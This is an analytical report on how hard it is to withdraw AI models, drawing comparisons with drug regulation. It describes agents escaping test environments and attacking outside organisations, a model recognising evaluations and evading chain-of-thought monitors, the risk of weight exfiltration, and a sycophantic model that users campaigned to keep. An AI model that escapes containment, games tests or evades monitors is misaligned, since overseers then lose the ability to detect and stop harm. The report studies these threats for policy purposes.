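The NTIA's report cites an early example. The developers of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Less than a month after they published the model, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect people. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapies such as Elevidys use them, so the work was probably legitimate. But it showed how quickly other people can reverse a developer's decision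 about what a model should not learn.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge without changing the model. When researchers gave a filtered model a relevant text, it could answer questions about biological threats that it had not learned about in training. Filtering therefore protects much less against an expert who already has the right papers than against someone who does not know what to look for.

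## AI systems that influence their own deployment

A drug does not respond to being tested or withdrawn. Troglitazone, for example, was as toxic in a clinical trial as in ordinary use. Patients and manufacturers do respond, as when patients campaigned for alosetron or Amgen refused to withdraw Tavneos.

AI models also have makers and users with something to lose. But unlike a drug, a model can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and a model that works as an agent can interfere with the computers meant to contain it.

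An AI system can make testing, monitoring and withdrawal less effective through its users, its test results, its actions or its developer's reliance on it, even if it has no wish to stay in use.

| How a system can affect its own use | What becomes harder | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users grow attached to it | Deciding to remove it | Strong: protests reversed one removal, though not one made for safety |
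| It behaves differently in tests | Detecting its faults | Good that models recognise some tests, weaker on how differently they then behave |
| It acts outside its permitted limits | Containing and stopping it | Strong that agents have left test environments, weak that any tried to avoid withdrawal |
| Its developer relies on it | Doing without it | Strong that developers rely on AI, weak that this has prevented a removal |

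### The return of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It removed the model from ChatGPT that August, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers sent so many requests for GPT-4o that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

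Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI (2026) says their comments shaped the personality of its next models, so these users influenced GPT-4o's successors as well as its return. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share may understate how many people were attached to it, because users without a subscription could not choose it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and even 0.1% of that number would be half a million people.

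*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o shortly before its retirement. This was possible because developers could still send requests to the model from their own programs, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. The retirement therefore removed the main way to access GPT-4o but did not end exposure to it.

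The return of GPT-4o is strong evidence that users can reverse a company's decision to remove a model, but much weaker evidence that they could block a withdrawal made for safety. OpenAI was replacing an old product and gave up little by bringing it back. If GPT-4o had been giving people dangerous medical advice, the company might have refused to restore it.

None of this requires intent by the model. Training on users' ratings, as in the April update, can produce a model that users become attached to without anyone planning it. This makes the problem more likely to recur, because any company that trains on approval could do the same by accident.

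Opioid painkillers are the closest medical comparison. A patient who takes them for a long time becomes physically dependent and falls ill if they stop suddenly. The 2022 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggests that people who have taken opioids for a year or more will find it easier to tolerate cutting the dose by about 10% a month, or more slowly. Stopping safely can therefore take most of a year or longer.

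A patient's distress on stopping an opioid is partly an effect of the drug, so it does not show that the drug was treating the pain well. Similarly, the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal did not show that the model was good for the people who wanted it. The FDA had better evidence about alosetron because it had both patients' letters and a trial in which the drug had relieved symptoms.

A company that expects users to be distressed when it retires a model can plan for it. OpenAI announced the final retirement 15 days in advance, whereas Britain gave existing Tavneos patients six months to find an alternative. The comparison with opioid withdrawal has limits, since losing a chatbot does not cause sweating and vomiting, and preferring one model's style is not an addiction.

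### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn similar behavior without anyone intending it, because training rewards answers that score well and clues about the scoring can help the model produce them.

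OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how feedback or oversight works outside the situation described in a prompt. For example, a model might write that a request looks like a test and that a grader will probably check for deception. OpenAI points out that metagaming is harmless by itself, since a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But a model has to reason about monitoring before it can evade it.

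Test recognition also undermines the arithmetic behind safety testing. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour at one in 1,000. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises a share q of n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other n(1 − q) tests provide any information, and the limit becomes

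p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − q)]

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the 3,000 clean results count as only 300, and the highest plausible rate rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results cannot rule out any rate. A drug company that doubts its results can enrol more patients, but an AI developer in this position needs tests that are harder to recognise.

Nobody can measure q directly, so developers estimate it mainly from a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor through these notes, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026). In November, the system card (the report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, described more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better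 at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

If the next model mentions tests less often, that won't settle the matter either. It may recognise fewer tests, or it may no longer write such thoughts down, a possibility OpenAI itself raises.

This makes good test results hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases.

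Astra may be much better behaved, but it may also have recognised some of the scenarios as tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It told readers to consider the result alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

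Sceptics can fairly object that many of these tests are artificial. For example, a researcher may leave a password in a made-up company's files to see whether the model uses it, which few real employers would do. A model might treat the test as a game and misbehave more than it would at work, or recognise the test and misbehave less. So these tests are good evidence that models can tell some tests from real use, but they cannot reliably measure how often models misbehave in real use.

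More realistic tests would help. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI now replays records of real work done with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how a new model behaves. Limited real use can reveal still more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This is the same process as pharmacovigilance, but it exposes far fewer people.

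### Agents that left their test environments

A rollback depends on a hosted model staying where its provider can control it. In the July break-in, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during testing and then attacked three organisations.

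OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August. The pause lasted two weeks. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none, and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question.

This time the monitoring worked, but stopping the run was slow. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

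OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added protections. It also decided never to resume training the model involved and to start a new run instead.

People did stop these systems, which is the best argument against the view that withdrawal has already failed. The agents also seem to have broken their limits while pursuing tasks that people had set them, so the incidents are poor evidence that agents try to avoid being switched off. But an agent with an ordinary goal, such as answering a research question, can still defeat a safeguard, and 150 minutes is a long time for software that works faster than the people watching it.

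The known incidents are only the ones that somebody noticed. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The delay of about three months is much closer to the pace of drug safety than to that of the GPT-4o rollback.

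The most serious failure would be for an agent to copy its own model's weights to a computer its provider doesn't control. The provider could then switch off only its own copy. Microsoft had a similar problem when it deleted WizardLM-2 from its page after other people had downloaded the model.

### When the developer needs the model

The FDA can keep working when a drug is withdrawn, but withdrawing an AI model could disrupt the company that has to investigate it. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

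Anthropic expects this reliance to grow. In June 2026 it warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors, with people less and less involved. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. Predicting very powerful AI may attract investors, so the two-year figure deserves some caution, but the reliance on AI to write code already exists.

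Reliance raises the amount of evidence a company will want before it removes a model. Let H be the harm that a suspected fault would cause if it is real, and C the cost of doing without the model while staff investigate. If P is the probability that the fault is real, removal is worthwhile when

P × H > C

Suppose a company suspects that its AI model has a fault that would do $100 million of damage. If a month without the model costs $1 million, the company should remove it once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. If engineers have come to depend on the model and the month would cost $40 million, the company would wait until the chance exceeded 40%. Their dependence gives the company a reason to tolerate an equally dangerous fault for longer.

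Much of the harm may also fall on other people, while the company bears nearly all of the cost of removal. If the company counts only half of the $100 million as its own loss, its threshold doubles to 80%. When a drug for a rare disease is withdrawn, the patients may have no alternative, whereas with AI the party without an alternative may be the company that decides whether to remove the system.

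Withdrawing a model may keep getting harder even if the model does not improve. Engineers will take longer to maintain software without AI's help if they did not write it themselves. AI also does some of the safety work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environments where it trains new ones, and it uses agents to search for misuse after release. If OpenAI had to withdraw those models, it would lose some of its ability to check their replacements.

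A faulty model could also leave errors in the code or data used to train the next one, much as DES harmed the children of women who took it during pregnancy. Rolling back the first model would not correct its successor, so developers would have to find the work the faulty model had done and recheck it.

So far there is little sign that reliance has prevented a company from stopping when it wanted to. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

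But these pauses mainly held back new models, which employees could do without more easily than the ones they used every day. A better test would be for a company to switch off its main programming model for a week, as a drill, and see which work stopped. It would then know C before it had to decide in an emergency.

### Halts, staged reviews and waiting periods

After the September incident, OpenAI introduced a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs.

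If staff had used a working 35-second halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert on 20 September, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of two hours and 48 minutes. Most of those 19 minutes would have gone on detection, so an even faster halt would help very little. Faster detection would help more. A model's ability to evade monitors therefore matters, because staff cannot order a halt until they know about the behaviour.

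The system also stops models if the system itself breaks down. Under drug regulation, by contrast, every approved drug would stay on sale if the FDA closed for a month. Stopping by default is reasonable for research models because a false alarm usually wastes some of a company's computing time, whereas patients who suddenly lose a medicine may become ill.

The halt is part of a wider plan, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. The plan divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next.

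| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's own training, filters and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model because it does not think that training alone can yet prevent harm. Internal deployment is much riskier because the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so a failure could damage the systems that staff would use to respond. Drug trials also expand in stages, but a drug cannot alter the hospital's records.

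The plan's weakness is that OpenAI reviews its own models while competing to release them. In November it let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin examining its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes and publishing the assessors' findings. Using outside assessors is a clear improvement, but unlike a drug regulator, they cannot refuse approval.

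OpenAI went further in principle in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documents should be required before developers continue any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that AI developers cannot yet match that rigour. Like drug law, this would put the burden of proof on the company, and it would do so before the model is finished.

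It's less clear whether current law applies that early, because the AI Act has an exemption for research. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents hit any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. The wait gives staff time to find a model's faults before it can pass them on to its successors and before researchers come to depend on it. Amodei also wants laws that set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

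Fourteen days should be enough to expose an obvious fault, but it is probably too short to expose a subtle error in training code that has no visible effect until the next model is finished months later. The wait also helps only if staff use it to look for faults. A company could make the wait more useful by specifying in advance which tests the model must pass, and by extending the wait if the results are unclear.

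In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but says they do not go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. A two-week wait is a small enough burden that other companies could adopt it without settling that dispute, but a company that believes its rivals are only a few months behind will be tempted to shorten it.
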